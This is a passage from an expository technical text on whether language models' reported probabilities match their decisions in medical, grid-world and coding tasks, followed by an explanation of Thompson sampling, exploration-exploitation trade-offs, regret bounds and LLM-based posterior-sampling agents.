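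Σ qₐUₐ − C(q).

The cost C is strictly convex, meaning a mixture of two different sets of probabilities has a lower cost than the average of their separate costs. Each belief therefore leads to exactly one best set of choice probabilities, from which the agent draws its action.

Softmax choice is the special case where C(q) = T Σ qₐ ln qₐ. The agent then maximises the same formula as for decoding temperature, with expected utility replacing log-probability, so qₐ is proportional to exp(Uₐ/T). This is Helzner's rule with α = 1/T. In the card game, "blue" has expected utility 0.7 and "red" 0.3, so the agent says "blue" 60% of the time at T = 1 and 98% at T = 0.1. If C is instead the divergence from an original model, the result is the optimum of KL-penalised reward training.

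Unlike decoding temperature, expected utility accounts for the loss from each error. The doctor whose average loss is 8 from treating and 20 from not treating would treat 98% of patients under softmax choice with T = 3. Applying a decoding temperature to the forecast could not raise that share above half.

Probability matching also fits the definition. Suppose an agent earns 1 for a correct guess, says "blue" with probability q, and has the cost C = −q(1 − q), which amounts to a bonus for being unpredictable. It maximises

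qp + (1 − q)(1 − p) + q(1 − q),

whose slope is 2p − 2q, so the best q is exactly p. A test based on this class can therefore show whether a belief governs an agent's choices, but not whether the agent chooses well.

Yamin and colleagues let utilities depend only on the action and the true state, not on other details of the case. Without this restriction, one could explain any decision by saying that the agent likes treating patients with that particular description.

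### Two tests of a reported belief

The tests need many cases with known outcomes. For each case, the researchers ask for a probability in one conversation and a decision in another, so the model can't adjust its decision to fit a number it has just written.

The first test checks whether the action contains information about the truth that the reported probability does not. Suppose a model reports a 30% chance of illness for each of 1,000 patients. It treats 400 of them, and 300 of the 1,000 turn out to be ill.

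| | Treated (400) | Not treated (600) |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, if the report contains everything relevant | 120 (30%) | 180 (30%) |
| Ill, if the decisions contain more | 200 (50%) | 100 (17%) |

The report is perfectly calibrated in both rows, but in the second row the model treats sick patients more often than healthy ones. No choice of utilities can explain this, because an agent that believed every patient had a 30% chance of being sick would treat both groups at the same rate, even if it decided partly at random. In the second row, predicting illness from the report alone gives an average squared error of 0.21. Using the decisions as well can reduce the error to 0.183, a 13% improvement.

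The second test is whether choices shift consistently as the reported probability rises. If there are two actions, the agent must never choose one of them less often as that probability rises. The condition is looser with more actions, because a middle option such as referring the patient can become more common and then less common. Let dₐ be how much more action a is worth if the patient is ill than if the patient is healthy. As the reported probability rises, the average of dₐ, weighted by how often the agent takes each action, must rise whenever the choice probabilities change.

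| Reported probability | Diagnoses illness | Defers | Diagnoses health | Weighted average of d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 15% | 80% | 0.125 |
| 40% | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0.50 |
| 70% | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.75 |

Here d is 1 for diagnosing illness, 0.5 for deferring and 0 for diagnosing health. Since the true values are unknown, the researchers search for any values that make the average rise, and an agent fails only if they find none. The test is lenient, since even an agent that diagnosed illness less often as its reported probability of illness rose could pass, with values that favor wrong diagnoses.

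Yamin and colleagues prove that there is an agent of this kind (with a slightly weaker condition on C) that holds the reported beliefs and behaves exactly like the model if and only if the model meets both conditions. Neither condition is enough alone. For example, a model that reports random numbers and acts at random meets the first condition, because its actions give no information about the patient.

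Passing both tests doesn't show that a model reports its probabilities honestly. A model that halved every probability before reporting it would still pass, because halving preserves the information in the reports and their order. Yamin and colleagues therefore describe a pass as a failure to disprove the report.

### Results on four medical tasks

The tests covered GPT-5 at minimal and high reasoning effort, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. Two tasks, on structural heart disease and diabetes, used real records. Two others, on fever and infant crying, used probability models that a paediatric specialist had built. Each model received 200 cases per task, five times each, and could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. The table shows how much adding the model's action to its reported probability improved a statistical prediction of the true diagnosis.

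| Model | Heart disease | Infant crying | Fever | Diabetes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 9.9% | 6.9% | 1.9% | 0.9% | 4.9% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 18.4% | 6.3% | −0.1% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.4% | −3.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 5.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.6% | 11.1% | 5.0% | 30.1% | 15.2% |

A more sensitive statistical test found extra information in the actions for all 16 combinations of model and task, and recalibrating the reports didn't remove it. So none of the reports fully captured what the model used. The size of the failure varies widely, but outside the heart disease task it is small for every model except Llama. Some of the zeros probably understate the failure, because an agent that defers on nearly every case reveals almost nothing through its actions and can pass even if its reports have no influence on them.

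The models did better on the second test. Their choices clearly shifted in a consistent direction in nine of the 16 combinations, and only Llama on the fever task clearly violated the condition. The results for the other six, including all four models on diabetes, were inconclusive.

A model can fail the first test without hiding anything. When a model answers the same question repeatedly, its reports vary, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 in these experiments. Suppose a model's underlying belief is 20% for some patients and 40% for others, but sampling noise makes it report 30% for all of them. If it treats only the second group, its actions carry information that its reports don't, even though both come from the same belief. Researchers need more than one answer per case to distinguish this noise from real incoherence.

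### One belief behind sixteen answers

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* treats each answer as a noisy reading of a hidden degree of belief between 0 and 1. The researchers asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three settings, always at temperature 1. Three questions asked how likely something was, and the other 13 asked for a decision. The settings were screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in transcripts of a party game, and predicting which version of a social science experiment had the higher average result.

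The researchers then estimated the belief behind each case, using a statistical model in which the log-odds of taking an action rise linearly with the log-odds of the belief. They estimated the belief from the likelihood questions and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then estimated it from the decisions and used it to predict the answers to the likelihood questions. For the most capable language models, the predictions ranked 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions were much worse for weaker models. Allowing two hidden numbers per case instead of one didn't improve the predictions.

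A single stated probability did almost as well as all the other answers together. For the best models, it achieved over 90% of the full set of answers' advantage over guessing. For example, if the full set ordered 90% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, the stated probability alone would order at least 86% correctly.

The same experiment shows how choices depend on belief. A probability matcher would act at a rate proportional to its belief, which would appear on a graph as a straight diagonal line. The weaker models acted more often as their belief rose, but the increase was slow and noisy. The stronger models' graphs were closer to a step, because they almost never acted below some level of belief and almost always acted above it, as an agent that maximises expected utility would. The models were sampled at temperature 1, so the step must come from the models themselves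 and not from the decoding setting.

A model may still switch from not acting to acting at the wrong probability. Twelve of the decisions came with instructions that implied a threshold of 5%, 10%, 20% or 33.3%, expressed as a probability, a ratio of costs or betting odds. The researchers estimated the belief at which each model was equally likely to act or not, and compared it with the instructed threshold. Of the three models they plotted, GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest, came closest to following the instructions. The thresholds of the other two, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 32B, depended on the wording and were often higher for a bet than for the same decision described in terms of costs.

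A mismatch between a model's reported probabilities and its actions matters even when the reports are accurate. Suppose a user sets a screening threshold of 10%, which implies that a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, but the model screens only above 25%. If a false alarm counts as a loss of 1, the expected loss for a patient with a 20% chance of disease is 0.8 with screening and 1.8 without it. The model would report 20% correctly and rank the patient correctly among the others, but still make the worse choice.

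A model can reason its way to different beliefs about the same case. The researchers sampled several lines of reasoning from Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, then asked for a probability several times after each. About half the variation in a model's answers to a given case came from differences between lines of reasoning. Predictions of its decisions were also generally better when the report and the decision followed the same reasoning. A probability from a fresh conversation may therefore be a fair sample of what the model tends to believe but a poor guide to the belief behind a particular action.

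### Do models adopt the user's costs?

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), Yamin, Tang and colleagues studied the same four models and medical tasks. Assuming softmax choice, they estimated the penalties for a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral that best explained each model's decisions, given its reported probabilities. They also asked the models to state these penalties. The table shows how often a model's decision was the best one given its reported probability and either the estimated or the stated penalties.

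| Model | Costs the model stated | Costs estimated from its decisions | Same, with its own reported probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |

The stated costs described behaviour poorly, and usually exaggerated how much worse the model treated a missed illness than a false alarm. The comparison favours the estimated costs unfairly, because the researchers chose them to fit these same decisions. Some models also deferred almost every time, and a very low cost of deferral fits that pattern without showing much coherence. But 24% is low for a choice among three actions, so GPT-5's stated priorities at minimal reasoning were of little use for predicting its actions.

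When the prompt specified the costs, the models usually moved towards the target those costs implied, though some moved only part of the way and others overshot. In a minority of cases, they moved in the wrong direction. GPT-5 with high reasoning was the most likely to end up near the target, and DeepSeek-R1 was the most likely to move the wrong way.

The last column of the table shows that including a model's own reported probability in the prompt changed its decisions, even though that probability adds no evidence about the patient. The models became more decisive, as if their loss functions now penalized deferring more. Supplying the true probability had a similar effect. Yamin and colleagues calculated how much the true probability should have reduced each model's losses if its loss function had stayed the same, but these predictions had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual reductions.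 After they re-estimated the loss functions from the new decisions, the correlation was 0.75. Telling a model the right probability can therefore change how it weighs errors as well as what it believes. A system avoids this side effect if it computes the decision outside the model.

### Separating bad beliefs from bad choices

An agent can lose utility because its belief is wrong or because it chooses badly given that belief. To measure the two separately, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used problems with known true probabilities and told the model the penalty for each error. They first calculated which action would be best if the model's reported probability were correct. The belief loss is the extra loss from taking this action instead of the truly best one. The optimisation residual is the further loss from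 the action the model actually took.

For the patient with a true 20% chance of illness, the average loss is 8 with treatment and 20 without. The best policy is to treat whenever the probability of illness is above 1/11.

| Reported probability | Action | Belief loss | Optimisation residual | Total regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Treats | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | Doesn't treat | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| 20% | Doesn't treat | 0 | 12 | 12 |
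| 5% | Treats | 12 | −12 | 0 |

In the last row, the agent makes the right choice despite its report, so the residual is negative. Anyone who checked only its decisions would find nothing wrong.

The main test gave a model a table of past cases, each with up to five yes-or-no features and an outcome, and then described a new case. In separate prompts, the model estimated the probability of a positive outcome and made decisions at nine cost ratios. These are the average results with three features, as a percentage of the largest loss a wrong action could cause.

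| Model and reasoning setting | Total regret | Belief loss | Optimisation residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, medium | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5, none | 2.9% | 0.7% | 2.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, none | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout, thinking | 2.9% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B, none | 14.9% | 1.7% | 13.1% |

GPT-5.5 had nearly the same belief loss with and without reasoning, but without reasoning it often failed to choose the action that its reported probability implied. To find out why, Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the probability and asked only for the decision. It reliably chose correctly with reasoning, but only 87% to 90% of the time without it, which suggests that it had trouble working out the best action even when it had the correct probability.

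The strongest models' remaining belief loss may hardly be an error. The true probabilities depended only on how many features were present, but the prompt didn't say so, and a model could reasonably look only at past cases that matched the new one exactly. When Sun and colleagues measured regret against the frequencies in those matching cases, GPT-5.5's regret with reasoning fell to about zero with both three and five features.

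They also tried to repair a weaker model, Qwen3-8B, using four kinds of reward training. The first rewarded accurate probabilities, and the second rewarded good decisions. The third used both rewards, on separate examples. The fourth had the model report a probability, then rewarded it for choosing the action that its report implied. One task was to forecast severe hail around Denver and decide whether to issue a warning. The table shows the change in average loss, in percentage points of the largest possible loss.

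| Training reward | Belief loss | Total regret, decision asked for separately | Total regret, decision after a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate probabilities | −12.5 | −2.4 | −11.1 |
| Good decisions | −2.0 | −18.4 | −3.2 |
| Both, on separate examples | −13.6 | −15.9 | −12.3 |
| Report, then matching action | −13.6 | −0.8 | −12.2 |

Rewarding accurate probabilities produced much better reports, but these hardly improved decisions unless the report was in the model's context when it decided. Rewarding decisions produced the best decisions and left the reports almost as bad as before. Most of the improvement in decisions disappeared when the model had to state a probability first, which suggests that it had learned to go from evidence to action without using the reported belief. Only training on both worked well whether or not the model stated a probability first. Results were similar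 on the clinical task, but on the synthetic tables, rewarding decisions alone helped less than the other methods.

Developers who reward only an agent's results may therefore improve its actions much more than the probabilities it reports. Whether the reports then match the actions better or worse depends on the task. After training on decisions alone, and when asked for decisions separately, Qwen3-8B chose the action implied by its report 12 percentage points less often on the hail task, but 18 points more often on the clinical task and 6 points more often on the synthetic tables.

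### The belief–action gap in a grid world

The studies so far involve single decisions. Okcu, Wang and colleagues followed an agent through a longer task in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (October 2026). The open-weight model gpt-oss-20b moved around a small grid, where it had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. The prompt showed the whole grid at every step. The researchers recorded 3,194 moves at temperature 0.7.

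For their main measure, they estimated the agent's beliefs from the model's internal activations, not from reported probabilities. They used probes, which are small classifiers trained to read information, such as the agent's position, from those activations. They estimated the agent's values with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from the agent's moves how much it seems to value each square it could move to.

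Expected regret is how much value an agent loses, on average over its belief, compared with knowing exactly where it is and making the best move. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 60% chance it is on square A and a 40% chance it is on square B. On A, moving left is worth 1 and moving right is worth 0. On B, the values are reversed. If the agent knew its square, it could always get 1. Since it doesn't, its best move is left, which is worth 0.6 on average. If it moves right, it gets 0.4 on average, so its expected regret is 0.6. Of this, 0.4 is the value of the missing information, which the agent couldn't recover by choosing a different move. The other 0.2 is the belief–action gap, the loss from not making the best move given what it believes.

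| Average over all moves | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief–action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of missing information | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Uncertainty of the decoded belief (entropy) | 1.494 | 2.085 |

The "before" column shows results when the researchers made the model choose a move without writing any reasoning. Reasoning cut the gap by 43%, even though the decoded belief became less certain. On positions excluded from the probes' training data, the gap fell by 37%, from 0.316 to 0.199. The agent seems to have made better use of what it knew about its position, rather than locating itself more precisely.

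These figures depend heavily on the estimates behind them. On unseen positions, the probes identified the agent's exact square only 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after. The model may have become less certain, or its position may only have become harder for a probe to read. The inferred values predicted 29.2% of held-out moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. Okcu and colleagues estimated the values separately before and after reasoning, so part of the fall in the gap could come from a better fit rather than a more consistent agent.

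The method also assumes softmax choice, which makes some gap inevitable. When two moves differ in value by 1, even an agent that follows the fitted rule exactly makes the worse move 27% of the time, so its average gap is 0.27. A positive gap can therefore reflect random choice, a failure to use what the agent knows, or an error in the estimated values.

Okcu and colleagues also measured when the agent settled on a move. They interrupted the reasoning at many points in 1,276 decisions, forced a choice, and recorded the probability of each move. The preferred move changed six times on average before settling, and the median decision settled 49% of the way through the reasoning. When the agent explicitly committed to a move in the text, it usually did so after its preference had settled, by a median of 523 tokens.

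On a smaller set of decisions, the researchers also asked the model direct questions about its surroundings as it reasoned. Its answers were about 83% accurate both before and after it settled on a move. The model changed its preferred move 682 times, and at least one of its six answers about the current position switched between right and wrong in only 14 of those cases. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it.

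Changing the model's written reasoning affected its move much more than changing its internal activations. When the researchers added a sentence stating that the model's second choice was correct, it switched to that move every time if its preference for its original move was below 70%, and 62.5% of the time if the preference was at least 95%. When they added a direction associated with another move to the activations, the model chose that move only 3.6% of the time, no more often than with a random direction. A probe can therefore find information that has little influence on a model's action, or at least no influence that these edits could control.

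### Reading a reported probability

Reported probabilities predict actions better for some models than for others. If GPT-5.6 Terra reports an 8% chance of kidney disease for one patient and 30% for another, we can be fairly confident that it is more inclined to screen the second. To predict whether it will screen the first, we also need to know the probability at which it starts screening, and for Terra the threshold in its instructions is a reasonable guess. For Gemma 3 4B, the order of the reports predicts its choices less reliably, and the threshold may change with the wording of the instruction. Reasoning effort can matter as much as the choice of model, since GPT-5.5 with reasoning off often acted against its own report on problems it otherwise solved almost perfectly.

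The evidence supports reading a strong model's report as a good summary of what the model tends to believe about a case. Even then, the report is weaker evidence of what drove any single action, because the model may have reasoned differently that time. Asking in the same conversation gets closer to the belief behind that action, but a report given before the decision can change it, and one given afterward may be written to agree with it. Most of these results also come from choices between two or three options with one unknown fact. The exception is the grid world, where a mid-sized model could describe its surroundings correctly and still make the wrong move.

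## When does sampling help an agent learn?

The argument for always taking a best action assumed that the action provides no useful information for later choices, which is often false. For example, an agent that always calls the same tool never learns how reliable the others are. It may do better in the long run by sometimes taking an action that currently looks worse. Sampling is one good way to decide when to do this, provided that the agent samples from its beliefs about which action is best rather than from its forecast of what will happen.

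### Exploration and exploitation

*A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Lv and Xie, 2026) describes a conflict between exploration, or trying new actions, and exploitation, or choosing actions already known to yield reward. In bandit problems, researchers use regret to measure how much reward an agent loses while learning, compared with always choosing the best action.

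*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three arms. An agent has tried arms 1 and 2 a thousand times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and arm 3 only five times, with 2 successes. A greedy agent always chooses the arm with the highest estimated success rate, so it picks arm 1. Further results will hardly change an estimate based on a thousand tries, so the agent will probably pick arm 1 forever, even though arm 3 could easily be better. Early luck can cause the same problem. If an arm with a 70% success rate succeeds on its first two tries, a greedy agent may never discover that the other two arms have success rates of 80% and 90%. The Gemma 2 models that settled early on one button had much the same problem.

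A common fix is to pick an arm at random in a fixed share of rounds. This wastes tries, because the agent tests arm 2 as often as arm 3 even though a thousand results have nearly ruled out arm 2. Softmax choice also picks the two arms about equally often, because it uses only their estimated success rates, which are similar, and ignores how much less the agent knows about arm 3.

### Thompson's rule

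Thompson (1933), in *On the likelihood that one unknown probability exceeds another*, developed a way to use small samples from different treatments to plan further research. According to *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (2025), the setting was a medical trial, where the aim is to benefit the patients while finding out which treatment is best.

The rule needs a probability distribution over each arm's unknown success rate θ. With a uniform prior, every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely before the first try. After s successes and f failures, Bayes' rule gives a posterior density proportional to θˢ(1 − θ)ᶠ, which statisticians call the Beta(s + 1, f + 1) distribution. A Beta(a, b) distribution has mean a/(a + b) and becomes narrower as a + b grows. In each round, the agent takes three steps:

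1. It draws one possible success rate for each arm from that arm's posterior.
2. It chooses the arm with the highest draw.
3. It observes the result and, for the chosen arm only, adds 1 to a after a success or to b after a failure.

Suppose arm A has had 7 successes and 3 failures, and arm B has had 1 success and 1 failure. Their posteriors are Beta(8, 4), with mean 0.67, and Beta(2, 2), with mean 0.5. If the agent draws 0.61 for A and 0.74 for B, it tries B. A draw from Beta(2, 2) falls below x with probability 3x² − 2x³. The averages of x² and x³ over A's posterior are 0.4615 and 0.3297, so B's draw is lower than A's with probability 3 × 0.4615 − 2 × 0.3297 = 0.725. The agent therefore tries B about 27% of the time.

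| Result of this round | New posterior | Chance of choosing B next |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | A: Beta(9, 4) | 24% |
| A fails | A: Beta(8, 5) | 34% |
| B succeeds | B: Beta(3, 2) | 41% |
| B fails | B: Beta(2, 3) | 14% |

Trying B changes the agent's later behaviour more than trying A, because the agent knows less about B. In the three-arm example, the rule picks arm 1 about 82% of the time, arm 3 about 18% and arm 2 almost never, so nearly all the exploration goes to arm 3, which might turn out to be best.

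Academics mostly ignored the rule for decades, though several rediscovered it. Russo and colleagues date the revival to two studies from 2010 and 2011 that showed how well it worked in practice. Companies including Google, Microsoft and Netflix have since used it.

### The chance of being best and the chance of success

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives "probability matching" as another name for Thompson sampling. The name is accurate, but it makes it easy to confuse the method with the mistake people make in guessing games. Thompson sampling chooses each arm with the probability that it is the best one, whereas the people who guessed green 70% of the time were matching the probability that the guess would be right.

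Thompson sampling and outcome matching differ most clearly when nothing remains to be learned. Suppose an agent knows for certain that arm A succeeds 70% of the time and arm B 30%. Thompson sampling then always draws 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, so it always chooses A and succeeds 70% of the time. An agent that matches outcomes chooses A on 70% of rounds and succeeds 58% of the time, however long it plays.

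A small programming error turns the first agent into the second. Russo and colleagues warn that the agent must draw a plausible success rate, not a plausible result. Suppose it instead draws one success or failure for each arm and picks the arm that did better, choosing at random if they tie. With the same two arms, the probability that A succeeds and the other arm fails is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and the probability of a tie is 0.42. The agent picks A in half of the ties, so it chooses A with probability 0.49 + 0.21 = 0.7, which is exact outcome matching.

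A language model's forecast of "success" with probability 0.7 could reflect a known success rate of 70%, or 70% confidence that the action always works and 30% that it never does. Trying the action would teach the agent something about the success rate only in the second case, so to explore sensibly, the agent needs to represent its uncertainty about that rate as well as the forecast.

### What the regret bound guarantees

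*A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* calls the rule a heuristic because Thompson did not derive it from a standard optimisation method such as dynamic programming, which would plan every future round at once. Researchers have still proved limits on how much reward it can lose.

*An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Thompson Sampling with Many Actions* builds on bounds by Russo and Van Roy that depend on how uncertain the agent is at the start. For K arms with rewards between 0 and 1, the expected total regret over T rounds is at most

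√(½ K H T),

where H is the entropy of the agent's initial belief about which arm is best. If pₖ is the probability that arm k is best, H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, which is zero if the agent already knows and ln K if every arm is equally likely.

The proof shows that in any round, the square of the expected regret is at most K/2 times the information the agent expects to gain about which arm is best. The agent can therefore have high expected regret only in rounds where it expects to learn a lot, and it can learn no more than H in total. The bound on total regret is largest when the agent gains this information evenly, at H/T per round. Expected regret is then at most √(KH/2T) per round and √(KHT/2) over all T rounds.

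With two arms that are equally likely to be best, the bound on regret is about 26 lost successes in 1,000 rounds and 263 in 100,000. The bound grows only tenfold when the number of rounds grows a hundredfold, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. Outcome matching between arms that succeed 70% and 30% of the time loses 120 successes in 1,000 rounds and 12,000 in 100,000.

The bound assumes that each action's average reward stays fixed and that the agent updates its beliefs exactly. It is an average over problems drawn from the agent's prior, so it gives no guarantee for an agent whose prior is badly wrong. For example, an agent that starts out certain that A is better will never try B. With many actions, the bound can be too loose to be useful because both K and H grow. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis* offers tighter bounds for cases where results for one action are informative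 about others.

However, efficient exploration doesn't require randomness. Upper-confidence-bound rules choose the arm whose highest plausible success rate is greatest. This leads the agent to try uncertain arms without any random draw, except perhaps to break ties. Russo and colleagues describe a simulated recommendation problem with 50 items, 10 of them shown at a time. An upper-confidence rule tuned to that problem performed best, with a total regret of 160. Thompson sampling had a regret of 183 without tuning, and the textbook upper-confidence rule had 711.

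### When the rule wastes reward

If the choice between A and B in the worked example is the last one, the agent should take A, which has an expected success rate of 67%. Thompson sampling takes B 27% of the time, which lowers the expected success rate to 62%. The agent gives up 4.6 percentage points for information it will never use. With many rounds left, that information could be worth having. If the agent could find out whether A or B is better, its expected success rate would rise to 71%, a gain of 4.2 points over always taking A in every later round.

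The sampling rule does not depend on how many rounds remain. Russo and colleagues imagine a gambler who plays a machine with many arms while waiting for friends. If the friends will probably arrive before the gambler could try each arm once, it's better to settle for the best of the first few. In the extreme case, an agent gets only one attempt at a task, and exploring is useful only if someone else can use what it learns.

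Exploration is also pointless if the feedback doesn't depend on the action. In the card game, the agent sees the next card whichever colour it names. Suppose it starts with a uniform prior over the share of blue cards, then sees 7 blue cards and 3 red ones. Thompson sampling names red whenever it draws a share below one half, which happens 11% of the time. The agent learns no more from those bets than it would from betting on blue.

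The opposite failure occurs when the most informative action is never the best one. Russo and colleagues describe a problem with k ordinary actions, one of which pays 1 while the rest pay nothing. An additional action always pays one half or less, but the amount reveals which ordinary action is the good one. Thompson sampling never takes the revealing action, since it can't be the best. With 100 ordinary actions, it tries them one at a time and fails 49.5 times on average before finding the good one. An agent that took the revealing action first would know which one was good after one round.

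Harmful errors are a greater concern for agents with access to real systems. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 10% chance that a script is safe, in which case running it gains 1 unit, and a 90% chance that it deletes data worth 1,000 units. Thompson sampling runs the script with probability 0.1, for an expected loss of about 90 units on the first decision. The regret bound provides little reassurance here because it grows in proportion to the range of possible rewards, which is about a thousand times wider than before. The agent could learn whether the script is safe with less risk by reading it or running it on a copy of the data.

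### Are a language model's draws already Thompson sampling?

Coding agents often write a program, run it against tests, read the errors and try again. *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (Menet, Hersche and colleagues, 2026) argues that a language model in such a loop approximates Thompson sampling without being designed to. Thompson sampling would choose each program with the probability that it is the best solution, given the task and the results so far. Pretraining text often contains a task description, some failed attempts and then a solution that works, as in a software project's change history. A model trained on the log score to predict the solution from the preceding text would learn a distribution over solutions, and sampling from it would be sampling from a belief about which program is best.

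When a task has one right answer, the two kinds of matching coincide, because the chance that a candidate is best is the chance that it is right. A calibrated model that samples its answer therefore does both. Whether sampling is sensible depends on what happens after a wrong answer. Suppose two possible fixes have probabilities of 70% and 30%, and a test rules out a wrong one. Sampling finds the right fix in 1.42 attempts on average, while trying the likelier one first takes 1.3. Menet and colleagues prove that if only one program behaviour is correct, the best k attempts are the k most probable behaviours. In practice, though, sampling avoids the need to list and rank the possible programs.

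The argument holds only under several conditions. First, the text that follows a failed attempt must usually be the solution. In real project histories it may well be another failed attempt, and a model that predicts the next attempt accurately would then reproduce mistakes as often as people make them. Second, the model must infer correctly from its own failures, even though it learned mostly from other people's. Third, it must not treat its own actions as evidence of what an expert would do, which is the problem the Bayesian control rule addresses. Finally, later training must not have sharpened the model's distribution. The main model in the experiments, Qwen3-235B, had been instruction-tuned, so it may not meet this condition.

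Menet and colleagues call their evidence for the approximation indirect. Over ten rounds, the tests the model wrote for itself stayed about as long and nearly as accurate, so it was not simply deleting the tests it failed. Consecutive programs also behaved alike increasingly often, with the rate rising from 56% in round 4 to 73% in round 10 on BigCodeBenchHard, a set of difficult programming tasks. A narrowing posterior would produce this rise, but so would any debugging that gradually settles on an answer.

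Exact Thompson sampling gives a more specific prediction. If the model's draws and the right answer follow the same posterior, a sampled program should match the right answer as often as two sampled programs match each other. The published figures for round 10 allow a rough check of this.

| Task set | Consecutive programs that behave alike | Programs that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBenchHard | 72.9% | 33.1% |
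| QiskitHumanEvalSim (quantum programming) | 88.3% | 56.2% |
| LeetCodeDataset (coding puzzles) | 88.9% | 72.1% |

The programs agreed with each other much more often (73%) than they were right (33%). The first figure may overstate agreement, since programs can pass and fail the same tests but differ elsewhere, and consecutive programs share most of their history. But a gap this large is hard to reconcile with draws from an accurate posterior. It looks more like the overconfidence that Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues found after instruction tuning.

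Feedback was very useful when it was reliable. With the true tests, the model solved 64%, 72% and 72% of the three task sets by the tenth round, while ten independent programs had a 46%, 68% and 29% chance of including at least one correct program. With only the tests it wrote itself, the model did just as well on the coding puzzles, improved by about 3 points on quantum programming and did not improve on BigCodeBenchHard.

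Menet and colleagues explain the difference by dividing regret into two parts. Running programs teaches the model about the software it is using, so the regret from uncertainty about the software grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. The model's own tests cannot resolve uncertainty about what the user wants, so that uncertainty adds the same amount of regret in every round. The coding puzzles usually include example inputs and outputs, which establish what the user wants. When a description of the hidden tests, with examples, was added to the quantum tasks, the improvement over ten rounds rose from 3.2 to 7.1 points. This explanation is convincing whether or not the model's draws are Thompson sampling.

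### Building the sampler explicitly

In *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, Arumugam and Griffiths (2025) used language models to carry out the steps of an existing algorithm instead of relying on a model to explore well by itself. The algorithm, posterior sampling for reinforcement learning, extends Thompson's rule to tasks with many steps. One model reads a written summary of what the agent knows and doesn't know, and proposes one complete hypothesis about how the task works. A second model acts as if that hypothesis were true until the attempt ends. A third then revises the summary based on what happened.

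The agent keeps the same hypothesis for a whole attempt so that it follows one plan long enough to test it. Suppose a reward lies ten steps away at one end of a corridor, and the agent doesn't know which end. If it draws a new hypothesis at every step, it keeps changing direction and has about one chance in 1,000 of walking straight to the reward. If it draws once, it walks to one end and learns where the reward is. Russo and colleagues show that the advantage of drawing once per attempt can be arbitrarily large. Ordinary sampling from a language model at every step doesn't keep the agent to one hypothesis, unless the written reasoning happens to carry a plan forward.

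Arumugam and Griffiths first tested GPT-4o on a bandit with five arms, one paying 60% of the time and the others 40%. The results depended heavily on the temperature of the model that proposed hypotheses. Even at temperature 1, its proposals in many runs favoured whichever arm had produced the most successes, so the agent behaved almost greedily. At 1.2 the agent explored more and had less regret over 100 rounds than classic Thompson sampling. However, the comparison used only 20 runs of the language model agent, and a rule that explores less than Thompson sampling can have less regret over a short period. The result at temperature 1 still counts against the idea that a model's ordinary draws already follow the posterior, because the model was given the right counts and asked for a plausible hypothesis, yet drew from too narrow a distribution.

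The agent also worked on tasks that classic versions of the algorithm can't handle because they involve language. It had to find a three-digit code in eight attempts, or a five-letter word in six, with feedback on each digit or letter. It had lower regret than three earlier designs for language model agents. In the word game, the best of those designs didn't significantly outperform the posterior-sampling agent running on GPT-4o, even when it ran on DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model.

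The agent's weaknesses were in its beliefs and its planning. In a simulated customer service task, GPT-4o wrote the initial list of possible causes and sometimes left out the real one, and the agent could not recover. When the researchers made sure the list included the real cause, and GPT-4o still had to judge its probability, the agent clearly beat the alternatives. In a task about swimming upstream against an unpredictable current, the agent failed with GPT-4o but matched the classic algorithm with o1-mini, a reasoning model. The planning problems returned when the researchers made the river longer.

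### Training a model to sample what may be best

Drawing a success rate for every option is impossible when the options are, for example, all proteins of up to 100 amino acids, which outnumber the atoms in the observable universe. Menet, Terzić and colleagues (2025), in *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, therefore train a language model so that the probability with which it writes each candidate approaches the probability that the candidate is best. A separate statistical model estimates each candidate's reward μ(x) and how uncertain that estimate is, σ(x). Training then increases

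Σ π(x) [μ(x) + σ(x) √(−2 ln π(x))],

where π(x) is the probability of writing candidate x. The second term is a bonus for candidates whose rewards are uncertain, and it is larger for those that the model seldom writes. After each round of training, the researchers measure the rewards of some new candidates and update the estimates.

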